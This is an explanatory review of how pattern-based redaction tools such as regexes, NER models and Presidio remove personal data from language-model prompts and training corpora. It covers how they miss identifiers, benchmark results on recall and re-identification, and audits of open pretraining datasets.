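# Limits of Pattern-Based Redaction of Personal Data in Language Model Inputs and Training Data

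## How pattern-based redaction works and where it is used

Pattern-based redaction automatically removes personal data from text. Software finds the data with regular expressions, which match strings in a fixed format such as email addresses, and with named entity recognition (NER), in which a trained model labels names, places, dates and similar items. It then deletes or replaces each match. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma et al., 2026) traces the method to systems that removed personal data from medical records using text templates and lists of known names. Companies now apply it to the text that goes into large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants.

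Personal data is usually called personally identifiable information (PII), meaning data that identifies a person, alone or combined with other data. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) separates direct identifiers from quasi-identifiers. A direct identifier, such as a full name or a phone number, points to one person by itself. A quasi-identifier, such as gender or a description of someone's appearance, fits many people, but several of them together may fit only one. Redaction tools mostly target direct identifiers. Presidio, a widely used open-source toolkit that Microsoft engineers maintain, detects "entities", which Microsoft defines as pieces of text that can directly identify an individual.

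### Matching a shape

A regular expression, or regex, describes a string character by character. Yashwant and colleagues' regex for email addresses requires a run of characters, an @ sign, a domain, and an ending of two or more letters. Their regex for US Social Security numbers requires three digits, two digits and four digits, separated by hyphens. Rules like these take very little compute and always give the same result on the same text.

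Some personal data has the same format as other text. Five digits, for example, may be a ZIP code or an order number. Yashwant and colleagues therefore match a ZIP code only after a two-letter state code, and a date of birth only after "DOB" or "Date of birth". The date rule leaves years of employment in the text, but it also leaves in any birthday mentioned in other words. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) treats a string as a driver's licence number only if a phrase such as "license number" appears within 60 characters of it.

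Some numbers include a check digit, such as the last digit of a payment card number. A redaction tool can verify it with a short sum called the Luhn algorithm, which doubles every second digit, counting from the right, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds up all the digits. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of ten. In 4111 1111 1111 1111, which software developers use for testing, the leading 4 becomes 8, seven of the ones become 2, and eight ones stay as they are, so the total is $8 + 7 \times 2 + 8 \times 1 = 30$ and the number passes. Jathanna uses a similar sum for US bank routing numbers and puts the chance that a random nine-digit string passes at about 10%. A checksum removes false matches but can't add true ones. If a customer mistypes one digit of a card number, the test fails and the fifteen correct digits stay in the text.

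A regex also depends on the exact characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, includes a second, wider @ sign that people read easily but an ordinary email pattern does not match. OpenAI's *Contains PII* says that the PII check in the company's guardrails library converts such characters to their normal form before searching. The check can optionally search for PII inside Base64, an encoding that turns data into a string of plain letters, digits and a few symbols.

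### Labelling words

Personal names have no fixed shape, so a regex can find only names that are already on a list. NER software instead splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model labels each one. *Token classification*, a lesson in Hugging Face's online course, describes one class for each type of entity plus one for "no entity". In practice each type usually has two labels, one for the token that begins an entity and one for the tokens that continue it. In "Greta Fontaine lives in Memphis", the model should label "Greta" as the beginning of a person, "Fontaine" as the continuation, "lives" and "in" as no entity, and "Memphis" as the beginning of a location. The software then joins the tokens of each entity into a span, giving "Greta Fontaine" and "Memphis", and records where each span starts and ends.

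A named entity recognition (NER) model learns from sentences that people labelled by hand, and it makes mistakes that a person writing rules would not. Yashwant and colleagues ran spaCy, a popular open-source NER library, on invented resumes for warehouse jobs. It tagged "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person, and it sometimes extended a name past a line break into the address below. They cut every name at the line break and added a short list of words that cannot be part of a name. They also added a rule that needs no model. A service that handles a customer's ticket or an employee's file generally has that person's name in its own records, so it can search the text for the full name and its parts.

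### Combining and scoring the finds

Presidio runs many detectors, called recognizers, over the same text. According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, a recognizer can be a set of rules, a trained model or a mix of the two, and it returns a type, position and score for each match. The types include person, location, email address, phone number and many national identifiers, such as Australian tax file numbers and Thai identity numbers.

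The score indicates how likely a match is to be real, and nearby words can raise it. Microsoft's tutorial *Example 6* defines a weak ZIP code pattern that matches any five digits and gives it a score of 0.01. When the word "zip" appears nearby, Presidio adds 0.35, for a total of 0.36. It then raises the score to 0.4, its minimum for matches with supporting context. A user who sets the acceptance threshold at 0.3 would accept the ZIP code as a match and reject a five-digit order number without "zip" nearby.

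Lowering the threshold tends to raise recall, the share of the true identifiers in a text that the tool finds, but reduce precision, the share of its finds that are true identifiers. deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework for building language model applications, sets a default of 0.35 in its Presidio component. It suggests something like 0.7 for users who need to trust each find, and going lower when a missed identifier is the bigger risk. Yashwant and colleagues used 0.4.

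spaCy does not always supply a probability for a name, so Jathanna assigned fixed scores of 0.88 to any person and 0.85 to any city or country. When all detections of a type have the same score, a threshold can only keep or discard them all, so it cannot separate the good ones from the doubtful ones.

Matches from different recognizers can also overlap. Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer*, which documents the part of the toolkit that replaces detected text, gives rules for these cases. If two matches cover the same characters, the tool uses the one with the higher score. If one match lies inside another, it uses the longer one regardless of score. If two matches overlap only in part, it replaces both, so "I'm George Washington Square Park" can become "I'm" and a person placeholder followed directly by a location placeholder.

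### One message, before and after

Suppose that someone types the following into a company's chat assistant. The person and the details are invented.

> Hi, I'm Dana Whitlow. My email is dana.whitlow@example.com and my phone number is 202-555-0142. I'm a 41-year-old nurse in the river town where the paper mill closed last spring. How do I ask my manager for medical leave?

With the settings that Yashwant and colleagues chose, Presidio should return three finds that matter. The NER model labels "Dana Whitlow" as a person. A regex matches the email address, and if the recognizer for web addresses also matches "example.com", the longer find takes precedence. The phone number fits the expected format and has the words "phone number" in front of it. The result is this:

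> Hi, I'm [PERSON_1]. My email is [EMAIL_ADDRESS_1] and my phone number is [PHONE_NUMBER_1]. I'm a 41-year-old nurse in the river town where the paper mill closed last spring. How do I ask my manager for medical leave?

Redaction removed every direct identifier but left the most revealing sentence intact. Anyone from the region could name the town, which may have few nurses of that age. A reader who identifies the nurse also learns about the medical leave.

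Turning on more types would have a limited effect. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists a date type that covers relative dates, so Presidio might remove "last spring". Amazon's filter for its Bedrock model service has a type for ages, according to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, and would probably catch the 41. Neither list has a type for occupations. Presidio's location type covers named places, and "the river town" is not a name. Lowering the threshold would not help either, because no recognizer has matched these words, so they have no score.

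A developer could add "nurse" to a list of forbidden words, but could not anticipate every detail like the paper mill. Lukas and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no publicly available NER model tagged this kind of PII, because detecting it requires understanding the language. Jathanna's tool tries to catch ten combinations of fields that together identify a person. The one Jathanna ranks as most significant is ZIP code, date of birth and gender, none of which the nurse's message includes.

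### What goes in the gap

The simplest method deletes the detected text, which can leave a sentence like "Hi, I'm ." Masking overwrites some or all of the characters with a symbol, and many companies keep the last four digits of a phone or card number readable. By default, Presidio inserts a typed placeholder, the name of the entity type, which shows a reader or a language model what kind of information was removed.

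If every name is replaced with the same placeholder, two people in a text can look like one. To avoid this, Yashwant and colleagues number the placeholders, giving each distinct value its own number and ignoring case, so "ANDRE KOWALCZYK" and "Andre Kowalczyk" both become [PERSON_1]. But their scheme compares whole strings, so "Andre" alone later in the same resume becomes [PERSON_2], as if it were a different person.

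A consistent pseudonym replaces a name with the same code throughout a dataset. The software can compute the code with a salted hash, a function that mixes in a secret value and always gives the same output for the same name. Analysts can then follow one customer through a thousand conversations without seeing the customer's name. Lukas and colleagues warn that an attacker who sees the same pseudonym in many sentences can collect the details around it, and is more likely to identify the person from those combined details than from any single sentence. In their own experiments, they used the same mask for everything they redacted and accepted some loss of usefulness.

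A surrogate is a realistic false value. Jathanna objects to placeholders because a user who asks for help drafting a letter under their real name gets a response addressed to "[PERSON]". SurrogateShield, a program that runs on the user's own device, sends the model an invented name and number instead, keeps an encrypted table matching them to the originals, and restores the originals in the reply. Surrogates also help hide names the filter misses, since a reader cannot easily tell them from the invented ones, whereas any name left among placeholders is obviously real.

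### Four places where organisations redact

**Prompts.** A business that builds on a language model often sends its text to an outside provider. Jathanna lists the risks as a breach, a subpoena, a dishonest insider or a change in the provider's privacy policy. If the business redacts a prompt before sending it, the provider never receives the values that were removed. LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking* describes a typical arrangement. Gateway software between a company's applications and the model passes each message through Presidio, forwards the redacted version, and can restore the original values in the answer. The added delay is seldom a problem. Yashwant and colleagues measured a median of about 38 milliseconds for Presidio on a short resume, compared with roughly nine seconds for the model call. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2025) reports using Presidio when connecting language models to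 the systems of clients with strict data-sharing rules, but cautions that it "isn't foolproof".

The filter protects only the text that passes through it. Chat applications usually resend the earlier conversation with every new message, so a tool that cleans only the newest message lets the identifiers in earlier ones through each time. AWS notes that its own product does not check the data a model passes to external tools or the results they return. If an assistant looks up a customer record, the model could therefore receive an unredacted address even though the user's message was clean.

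Companies store chat logs to find faults and judge the quality of answers. This exposes the conversations to engineers and contractors who don't need to know who wrote them, and gives intruders another copy to steal. LiteLLM can redact only the log and send the model the original message. Amazon's filter masks what the model receives, but if a customer has turned on logging of model calls, the log keeps the original request. Customers who want to keep personal data out of those logs need a separate filter.

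**Fine-tuning sets.** Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as a firm's emails or a hospital's notes. The risk is memorization, a model's ability to reproduce specific content from its training data. A memorized name may appear to anyone who can use the model, while a name in a log is exposed only to people who can open the log. Lukas and colleagues give the example of a model trained on notes about cancer patients. If the model produces a patient's name, the name alone reveals the diagnosis, since everyone in the data had cancer. The pipeline they describe starts with redaction and the removal of duplicate records. It then adds a separate defence, training under differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can change the resulting model. Redaction would remove Dana Whitlow's name from such a dataset but leave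 the references to the nurse and the paper mill.

**Pretraining corpora** are the far larger collections, mostly of web pages, from which a model first learns language. The harm is again memorization, but many of the people affected never used a chatbot or agreed to anything. Their details are in the corpus because a forum post, a court notice or a club newsletter was online. Developers use much the same tools at this scale. For example, the PII module in NVIDIA's toolkit for preparing training data builds directly on Presidio's spaCy component and processes texts in batches, according to NVIDIA's *pii.custom_nlp_engine* documentation for version 0.25.7. Lukas and colleagues note that PII is hard to tag accurately without human curators, and that developers have to rely on NER for large datasets anyway. A pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to read through afterwards and find what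 the tagger missed.

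## Detection tests on labelled text

The most direct way to measure what redaction misses is to run it on text in which people have marked the identifiers. Researchers compare what the tool finds with the marks and calculate its recall and precision.

Both figures depend on what counts as a find. If a text contains the name "Greta Fontaine" and the tool removes only "Fontaine", an exact-match test counts a miss, while a character-level test gives more than half credit. If the tool removes the whole name but labels it an organisation, some researchers count an error and others a success, since the name is gone. In *PRvL*, Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025) scored redaction on 1,000 test examples, both with and without requiring the right label. An NER model based on BERT, a language model often used for classifying text, found 98.2% of the identifiers under either rule. Mixtral, a larger language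 model that they trained to redact, found 95.7% when any label would do and 83.1% when the label had to be right. Two studies can therefore report quite different recall for tools that leak the same names.

### Four designs on a hundred resumes

Yashwant and colleagues published a small, clean test in November 2026. They wrote a program that generated 100 resumes for warehouse jobs, averaging 523 characters. Each resume contained nine scored identifiers and six business terms, such as skills and employers, that redaction should leave in place. They counted an identifier as leaked if it was still in the output as a whole word.

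All four designs used the rule that removes the name of the person whose file it is. The first added only regexes, and the second added Presidio. The third used Presidio for names and regexes for everything else, and the fourth replaced Presidio with spaCy's NER component alone.

| Design | Median time per resume | Identifiers caught | Business terms kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regex only | 0.20 ms | 800 of 900 (88.9%) | 600 of 600 |
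| Presidio | 37.59 ms | 900 of 900 | 600 of 600 |
| Presidio for names, regex for the rest | 30.23 ms | 900 of 900 | 600 of 600 |
| spaCy for names, regex for the rest | 13.48 ms | 900 of 900 | 600 of 600 |

The regex-only design missed the name of the applicant's reference in every resume. Its 88.9% is therefore eight identifiers out of nine, and it reflects the resume template as much as the tool. With two references per resume, the same rules would have caught nine of eleven identifiers, or 82%, and with no references they would have caught all of them.

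The three perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. The known-person rule catches the applicant's name and patterns catch the numbers and addresses, so the NER model was needed only for the references, whose names the generator drew from a list of five. Recognising those five names, repeated over 100 resumes, was enough for 100% recall. The perfect retention of business terms depended on the list of exceptions for words such as "jack". Yashwant and colleagues warn against reading their 100% as a general result and expect every design to miss something on real text. Their timings are more informative, although they come from a single workstation. Dropping everything in spaCy except NER cut the delay by almost two thirds without reducing recall.

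### Longer documents and disputed labels

*REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much harder test, with 200 documents of up to ten pages, including tax forms, discharge summaries, leases, emails and server logs. The median document has 108 annotations, compared with three to seven in the synthetic datasets that most developers use to test PII tools.

The labels come in two classes. Mandatory items, such as passwords, should go in any setting. Contextual items are ones that a reasonable person might keep or remove depending on who will read the text. The scoring rule, which Brynjólfsson and colleagues call the R-Score, rewards a tool only for mandatory items:

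$$R = \frac{\text{mandatory items covered}}{\text{mandatory items} + \text{penalties for badly cut contextual items} + \text{penalties for harmless text removed}}$$

The R-Score doesn't penalise a tool for removing a contextual item entirely or leaving it intact, only for removing part of it. Suppose a document has ten mandatory items, and a tool removes nine of them, along with harmless words in two places. Its recall is 90%, but its R-Score is $9/(10+2) = 0.75$. The penalty doubles if a tool removes all the text between two labelled items.

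Brynjólfsson and colleagues scored 35 model entries. The best small BERT-type NER model reached 0.58, the same as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a dedicated redaction model. The largest general-purpose language models, which worked on each document through a file-editing tool, averaged 0.71.

Eighty-five volunteers in the United States, all with university degrees, also worked on 25-line passages. They redacted 89.4% of the mandatory items and left 94.1% of the unlabelled gaps alone, but they redacted only 47.7% of the contextual items. Some redacted every contextual item and others hardly any, so the average reflects different policies rather than shared uncertainty. The volunteers' majority decisions scored 0.77, while the large models scored 0.81 on the same 48 documents. The volunteers lost points mainly by removing too much. On medical text their average was only 0.64.

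### Why detectors miss identifiers

Fixed formats are the easiest case for a regex, but recall still varies. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, studied 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. A team of nine had marked the sensitive details by hand. On 1,773 of these documents, Presidio found the Social Security number in 97% of the documents that had one, Google's detector in 93%, Amazon's in 77% and Microsoft Azure's in 70%. The pages are images, so a detector can search only the text that recognition software extracts from them, and one misread digit or lost hyphen can stop a pattern from matching.

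Even in clean text, a phone number may appear as (555) 123-4567 or 5551234567. Locations vary more, from a city or street name to a full address. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports that Presidio detected emails reliably but often missed locations. *PIIBench* (2026), which merges several PII datasets into one test, reports that Presidio found none of the credit card numbers, although it has a recognizer for them. The recognizer's checksum may be the reason, since it would reject about nine in ten card numbers generated without regard to it.

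Names that look like ordinary words are a separate problem. For *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), Pham, Kairouz and colleagues collected about 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, bacterium or mineral. They put each name into two-sentence texts that would make sense with either meaning. One text describes finding "traces of Adomite", a surname that resembles the mineral adamite, at a work site. For comparison, they put popular American first names into the same texts.

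Flair, an NER library, labelled 96.5% of the popular names as people but only 76% of the ambiguous ones. PrivateAI, a commercial detector, caught 99.5% of the popular names and 63% of the ambiguous ones. None of the ten language models averaged much above 80% on the ambiguous names, though all ten now have successors. Mineral-like names were the hardest to detect, at 41% for Flair and 18% for PrivateAI.

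Not all of these errors leak a name. A tool that mistakes a surname for a company still removes it if the tool also redacts organisations. But the language models tended to leave mineral-like names out of their answers altogether, so those names would not be removed. Pham and colleagues also found that the same name could get different labels in different sentences. GPT-4o was inconsistent on at least 40% of the names.

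The texts are deliberately difficult. When Pham and colleagues asked 22 volunteers to sort the names, the volunteers recognised only 54% of the difficult human names and mistook 40% of the real names of places, minerals and other non-human things for people's names. The study shows that such names are missed, but it can't show how often they occur in a company's messages.

Two studies deal with other languages and naming traditions. In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested 13 combinations of language and country, including Polish, Vietnamese, Hindi, and both Brazilian and European Portuguese. For each one, they compared the best NER model they could find on Hugging Face with GPT-4o given a plain instruction and with their own system, RECAP.

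RECAP uses regexes for structured identifiers, with separate patterns for each country's identity numbers, and GPT-4o for names, addresses, usernames and passwords. When a number fits several patterns, GPT-4o assigns one label based on the sentence. A final step removes doubtful matches, such as the house number in "24 Lincoln Avenue" labelled as an age. RECAP found 60.5% of the identifiers, GPT-4o alone found 43.7% and the NER models found 36.2%.

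The NER figure reflects the test setup as well as language difficulty. The NER models have only four labels (person, organisation, location and miscellaneous), while the test text contained identifiers from a list of more than 300 types. Rajgarhia and colleagues also counted a detection only if it began and ended at exactly the right character.

Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, isolated the effect better by changing only the identifiers in English hospital discharge summaries. They filled the same notes with names, addresses and numbers from different naming traditions. A BERT model trained on notes with American identifiers found 99% of American identifiers, but its recall fell to 83% with French identifiers, 77% with Spanish ones and 75% with Bengali ones. Presidio's recall ranged from 85% on Bengali identifiers to 94% on Mandarin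 ones. After they added several traditions to the training notes, BERT's recall rose above 99% on all five, and it stayed at 98% or more on a tradition they had held back. The gaps in BERT's recall therefore come mostly from its training data, and more varied data can close much of them. Until then, the model is more likely to miss the personal data of people whose names were rare in its training data.

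Specialised text lowers recall even with American names. On the same kind of discharge summary, Presidio found 91% of the identifying words and pyDeid, a set of rules written for clinical notes, found 68%. Neither tool masks every kind of identifier in a hospital record. Zambare and colleagues give the example of a hospital name that contains a person's name, such as "Jack's Clinic", where a tool may mask only "Jack".

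The last cause is that the tool's list omits a type of personal data. Larson and Leach marked eleven kinds of sensitive detail, including place of birth, marital status, citizenship, health status and religious affiliation. Only two, Social Security number and age, had a detector in all four products. Seven had no detector in any product. The address and phone detectors could not distinguish home details from office ones, which matters in an archive full of business letterheads. *PIIBench* reports that the general and financial NER models it tested found no usernames, passwords, API keys or bank account numbers. Presidio's recall across all the types in that test was 13%. Such a low figure mainly reflects the difference between the tool's list and the test's, but the missed data still stays in the text.

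### Removing too much

A tool can reach perfect recall by deleting everything, so a test must also count the harmless text it removes. In Zambare and colleagues' test, Presidio's precision was 61%. In notes with 100 identifying words, Presidio would find 91 of them and remove about 149 words in total, 58 of which identify nobody. To see whether these extra deletions mattered, Zambare and colleagues had a language model judge how much clinical information survived. Presidio scored 0.89, and every other group of models scored about 0.99.

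Dates are a common source of these errors. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* reports many false positives for Presidio's date type. In an example from Garza and colleagues, a model masked the restaurant in a sentence about meeting at "Quantum Bistro", labelling it an organisation. Larger language models make the same mistake. Llama-70B, given one example in its prompt, found 97% of the identifying words in the discharge summaries, but a quarter of the words it marked were harmless.

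Over-redaction also weakens privacy indirectly. A support team that can't read its own tickets will raise the acceptance threshold or turn off detection of dates and locations, and either change lowers recall. Yashwant and colleagues recommend testing for both leaks and lost business terms before every change to the patterns or the model.

### From recall to leaky documents

Recall is an average over identifiers, but a person whose name stays in a document is exposed by a single miss. If a tool finds 97% of identifiers, a document has 20 of them and the misses are independent of one another, the chance that at least one gets through is

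$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 46\%.$$

If misses are independent, a tool with 99% recall has an 18% chance of missing at least one identifier in a document that contains 20. To bring that chance below 1%, the tool would have to find about 99.95% of identifiers, missing only one in 2,000. The median number of annotations in RedactionBench is 108, and for a document with that many identifiers, a tool with 97% recall has a 96% chance of missing at least one.

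In practice, misses are rarely independent, because whatever makes the tool miss one identifier in a document often makes it miss others. A surname that looks like a mineral may come up ten times in one letter, and a badly scanned page may have an error in every line. Suppose a tool finds 99% of identifiers in 95 documents out of 100, and only 59% in the other five, which contain names from a tradition that is rare in the model's training data. Average recall is again 97%. With 20 identifiers in each document, about 22 of the 100 documents now contain a miss, instead of 46. But the five difficult documents contain about 41 of the 60 missed identifiers, or roughly eight each, so a tool with high average recall can still work poorly for a small group of people.

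Dependence between misses can also make leaks more common than the formula predicts. In Yashwant and colleagues' test, the regex design caught 88.9% of identifiers. If its misses had been independent, about 65% of the resumes would have contained a leak. Instead, all 100 resumes did, because the design missed every name and each resume contained one.

A recall figure for a whole collection is of little use without a count of the documents in which the detector missed nothing. Larson and Leach report their figures for Social Security numbers by document. Azure's 70% means that its detector failed on about three in ten of the documents that contained such a number.

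### From marked words to people

Counting documents still leaves out the details that no one marked as identifiers. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first general text collection with labels for such details. The collection consists of 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which annotators labelled as if they had to anonymise them. For each personal detail, they recorded its category (such as a person or a place), whether it is a direct identifier or a quasi-identifier, whether it reveals something confidential (such as a health condition), and which other mentions in the judgment refer to the same person or thing.

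The links between mentions allow a stricter measure called entity recall, which counts a detail as protected only if the tool has masked every mention of it. If a judgment names a witness nine times and the tool masks eight, ordinary recall for that name is 89% and entity recall is zero. Pilán and colleagues' labels also allow entity recall to be calculated separately for direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers, which shows when a tool catches names but misses dates and places. The line between the two types depends on the setting, though, because a date of birth fits many people in a country but may fit only one in a small group.

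Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* that a test should count the facts a reader can still learn about each person. Their benchmark, SPIA, covers 1,712 people described in 144 of the court judgments and 531 short synthetic online texts. For each person, annotators listed what a reader could learn from the text, whether stated or implied, under 15 headings, including name, age, occupation, nationality and relationships.

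First, a tool redacts the document. Then a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, acts as the attacker. It reads the redacted version, lists the people in it and fills in as many of the 15 headings as it can for each one. Finally, the attacker's answers are compared with the annotators' list. A correct fact gets full marks, and a vaguer one, such as the state in place of the city, gets half marks.

In the message from the invented nurse, Dana Whitlow, Presidio removed the name, email address and phone number, so it scored 100% on direct identifiers. An annotator would list six facts about Whitlow: those three, the age, the occupation and the town. But an attacker who reads "a 41-year-old nurse" and works out the river town recovers three of the six, so protection is 50% by this measure.

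Oh and colleagues use two averages for the share of facts a tool hides. The collective rate pools all the facts in a document, and the individual rate calculates the share for each person and then averages those shares. Suppose a judgment reveals ten facts about the applicant, of which a tool hides eight, and two about a neighbour, of which it hides none. The collective rate is 8 out of 12, or 67%. The individual rate is the average of 80% and 0%, or 40%, which is lower because the unprotected neighbour counts as much as the applicant.

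Oh and colleagues' clearest result is for Longformer, an NER-type model that replaces identifiers with labels. On the court judgments, it masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers and 92.3% of the quasi-identifiers, both by the strict entity measure. But the collective protection rate was 33.0% and the individual rate 32.5%, so the attacker could still work out about two thirds of the facts. The gap was smaller on the short online texts, where the model masked 88.3% of the identifying words and protection was about 60%. Across all 19 redaction set-ups they tried, including ones built on large language models, the masking score exceeded the protection score by 10 to 61 percentage points. The ranking of the set-ups stayed almost the same when a different language model acted as the attacker.

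The protection rate can be low even if the attacker identified no one. SPIA gives a person's sex the same weight as a passport number, which Oh and colleagues list as a limitation, and "the applicant and her husband" reveals two facts that may be true of millions of people. The 33% measures how much of a description survives redaction, but identifying someone from it also depends on how many people fit that description.

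The benchmark also shows that protecting one person can leave others exposed. One of the methods Oh and colleagues tested has a language model rewrite the text repeatedly until an attacker can no longer profile a chosen person. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing the rewriting, the protection rate on the judgments was 47% for the chosen person and 36% across everyone in the document. Redaction that starts from the name of a known customer or employee can likewise miss other people in the text, such as the references in the warehouse resumes.

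### Invented text, fixed labels and no outside records

Much of the text in these tests is artificial. Yashwant and colleagues generated all of theirs, Rajgarhia and colleagues had experts write samples and insert made-up identifiers, and Pham and colleagues had a language model write the sentences. Zambare and colleagues used real hospital notes but filled the gaps with identifiers from Faker, a program that generates fake names and addresses from fixed lists. RedactionBench was meant to be realistic, but 99 of its 200 documents are synthetic.

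Made-up identifiers tend to follow recognizable patterns. Brynjólfsson and colleagues listed those they had to remove from their own data, including phone numbers with the exchange 555, digits in sequence and a few surnames that language models overuse, such as Okafor. The warehouse resumes contain both 555 numbers and an Okafor. A detector that learned from similar data will do better on such text than on real messages, while one that relies on checksums may do worse. The scanned tobacco documents are the main exception. On those, the four commercial and open-source detectors had recall between 70% and 97% even for numbers with a fixed format.

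The labels determine what counts as personal data, and researchers choose them differently. Larson and Leach did not label people's names, because names appear on almost every page of a business archive and most are harmless there. Yashwant and colleagues treated names as the main thing to remove, but kept the city, state and employer as useful business content. They reason that a city and state do not identify a person on their own, but also note that a name with a job title and an employer often does. A tool can therefore score 100% on either test and still leave in text that the other test would count as a leak.

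Most of the tests have no attacker either. Brynjólfsson and colleagues make the working assumption that whoever sees the redacted text cannot combine it with outside sources. SPIA includes an attacker, but it works only from the redacted text and whatever the model learned in training. Estimating how many people fit the remaining details requires population data, which a benchmark such as RAT-Bench adds. To identify the nurse, a reader would have to match the age, the job and the closed paper mill against an outside source, such as a hospital's staff page or the local newspaper.

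## Audits of training corpora and public chat datasets

Auditors search existing corpora and chat datasets for personal data, often after the makers have filtered them. Unlike the text used in labelled tests, much of which is artificial, this data is real and nobody has marked the identifiers in it. Auditors can therefore confirm what they find but cannot tell how much they missed.

### What open corpora filter out

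Few developers publish their pretraining data, but those who do usually say which identifiers they tried to remove. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) and *Dolma* (2024) document two very large collections made up mostly of English web text. *Krikri* (2025), *Apertus* (2025) and *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) cover the data used to train a Greek, a multilingual and a Hindi-English model. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes two trillion tokens of openly licensed text, and *The German Commons* (2025) describes a smaller openly licensed collection in German. *From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026) describes a small German model that runs on phones.

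| Documentation | Email addresses | Phone numbers | IP addresses | Bank or card numbers | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The FineWeb Datasets* | yes | no | public ones | no | no |
| *Krikri* | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| *Apertus* | yes | no | yes | bank | no |
| *Dolma* | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Langlais and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | bank | no |
| *The German Commons* | yes | yes | yes | both | no |
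| Gold and colleagues | yes | yes | no | both | no |
| *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* | yes | yes | not listed | not listed | yes |

Only the PARAM-1 filter covers names. FineWeb's filter would remove the email address from Dana Whitlow's message but leave the name and phone number. *EngGPT2* (2026), which documents a model trained partly on FineWeb's multilingual successor, says that names and phone numbers may still be in that data. It also describes an opt-out form for requesting removal, but people have to know they are in the corpus to use it.

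Speed explains much of this. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, say that tools such as Presidio do slightly better than regexes but are far too slow for a pretraining corpus. The three projects in the table that used Presidio applied it only to identifiers with a fixed format, which excludes the names its NER component is meant to detect.

Dolma's developers also used the number of matches on a page to decide whether to redact the page or drop it. If a page had one to five matches, they replaced each one with a placeholder. If it had six or more, they dropped the page, because a page full of phone numbers and email addresses probably holds other personal data too. They redacted about 0.02% of the web pages and dropped about 0.001%.

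Measured error rates are rare. Gold and colleagues write that regexes detect the four types of personal data they target "reliably", but give no figure. Langlais and colleagues found that Presidio's default settings identified only 55% to 60% of texts containing a phone number, because people write the numbers in many ways. Custom patterns raised this to 85%. Langlais and colleagues replaced the data they detected with surrogates.

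Subramani and colleagues measured the opposite error, matches that are not personal data. They searched the Pile, an open corpus of 383 billion tokens, with their own regexes and a set from *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a survey of open corpora. They checked 1,750 matches by hand, 250 for each type of identifier from each set. The 2023 phone pattern had a precision near zero and could not match numbers with the +1 country code. Some false matches are programming constants. For example, 2147483647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, has ten digits and begins with 214, a Dallas area code.

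Subramani and colleagues' own patterns reject numbers with impossible area codes and numbers near words such as "ISBN", but their average precision on phone numbers was still about 30%. According to Subramani and colleagues, the Dolma team used the older patterns. Many of the strings it masked as phone numbers were therefore probably something else.

### Keys and passwords in code

Programmers leave passwords and API keys in source code, a kind of personal data that none of the eight filters targets. An API key is a string of characters that gives a program access to an online service, and anyone who copies a working key can use the account behind it. Gold and colleagues also filtered the code that makes up a tenth of their training data, but their filter looks only for email addresses, phone numbers and bank or card numbers.

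BigCode, an open project that builds language models for programming, trained its own NER model, StarPII, because neither regexes nor commercial PII software worked well enough on code, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023). *StarCoder* (2023) reports that, to train the model, the project paid 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries to label names, usernames, email addresses, IP addresses, keys, passwords and ID numbers in 12,000 files of about 50 lines each. The workers marked 22,950 items and noted whether an item was confidential, a dummy value or part of a licence header, where authors usually give their names on purpose.

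StarPII's F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, was above 90% for names, email addresses and IP addresses, but 73% for passwords. A password can be any string, so the model has to rely on the surrounding code to recognize one.

BigCode's file selection probably inflates such scores. A random sample would contain few keys, so the project selected files in advance. For an earlier benchmark, described in *SantaCoder* (2023), it started with 4,000 files and kept 400 that were likely to contain PII, using the existing program detect-secrets to look for keys. For StarPII it pre-selected 7,100 of the 12,000 files. Kinds of key that the selection tools don't recognise are therefore less likely to appear in the labelled data used to train and test the model.

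Other developers have since adopted StarPII. *Granite Code Models* (2024) and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) both describe corpora redacted with it. The StarCoder 2 developers left the model unchanged but varied what they removed by source. They removed all six types that StarPII labels from source code and programmers' discussions, only names, keys and email addresses from software documentation, and only email addresses from scientific papers. In discussions, they replaced each participant's username with a number but left mentions of people who had not taken part. Because several developers use StarPII, any kind of password it tends to miss is likely to remain in several corpora.

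### The CommonPool audit

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough audit of a web dataset that its makers had already filtered. It examines DataComp CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion captioned web images meant for training models that link pictures and text. Users had downloaded the DataComp datasets more than two million times by the time of the audit. As the main privacy measure, the download program blurred faces marked by a detector called SCRFD unless the user turned this off. Nothing removed names from captions or text from pictures.

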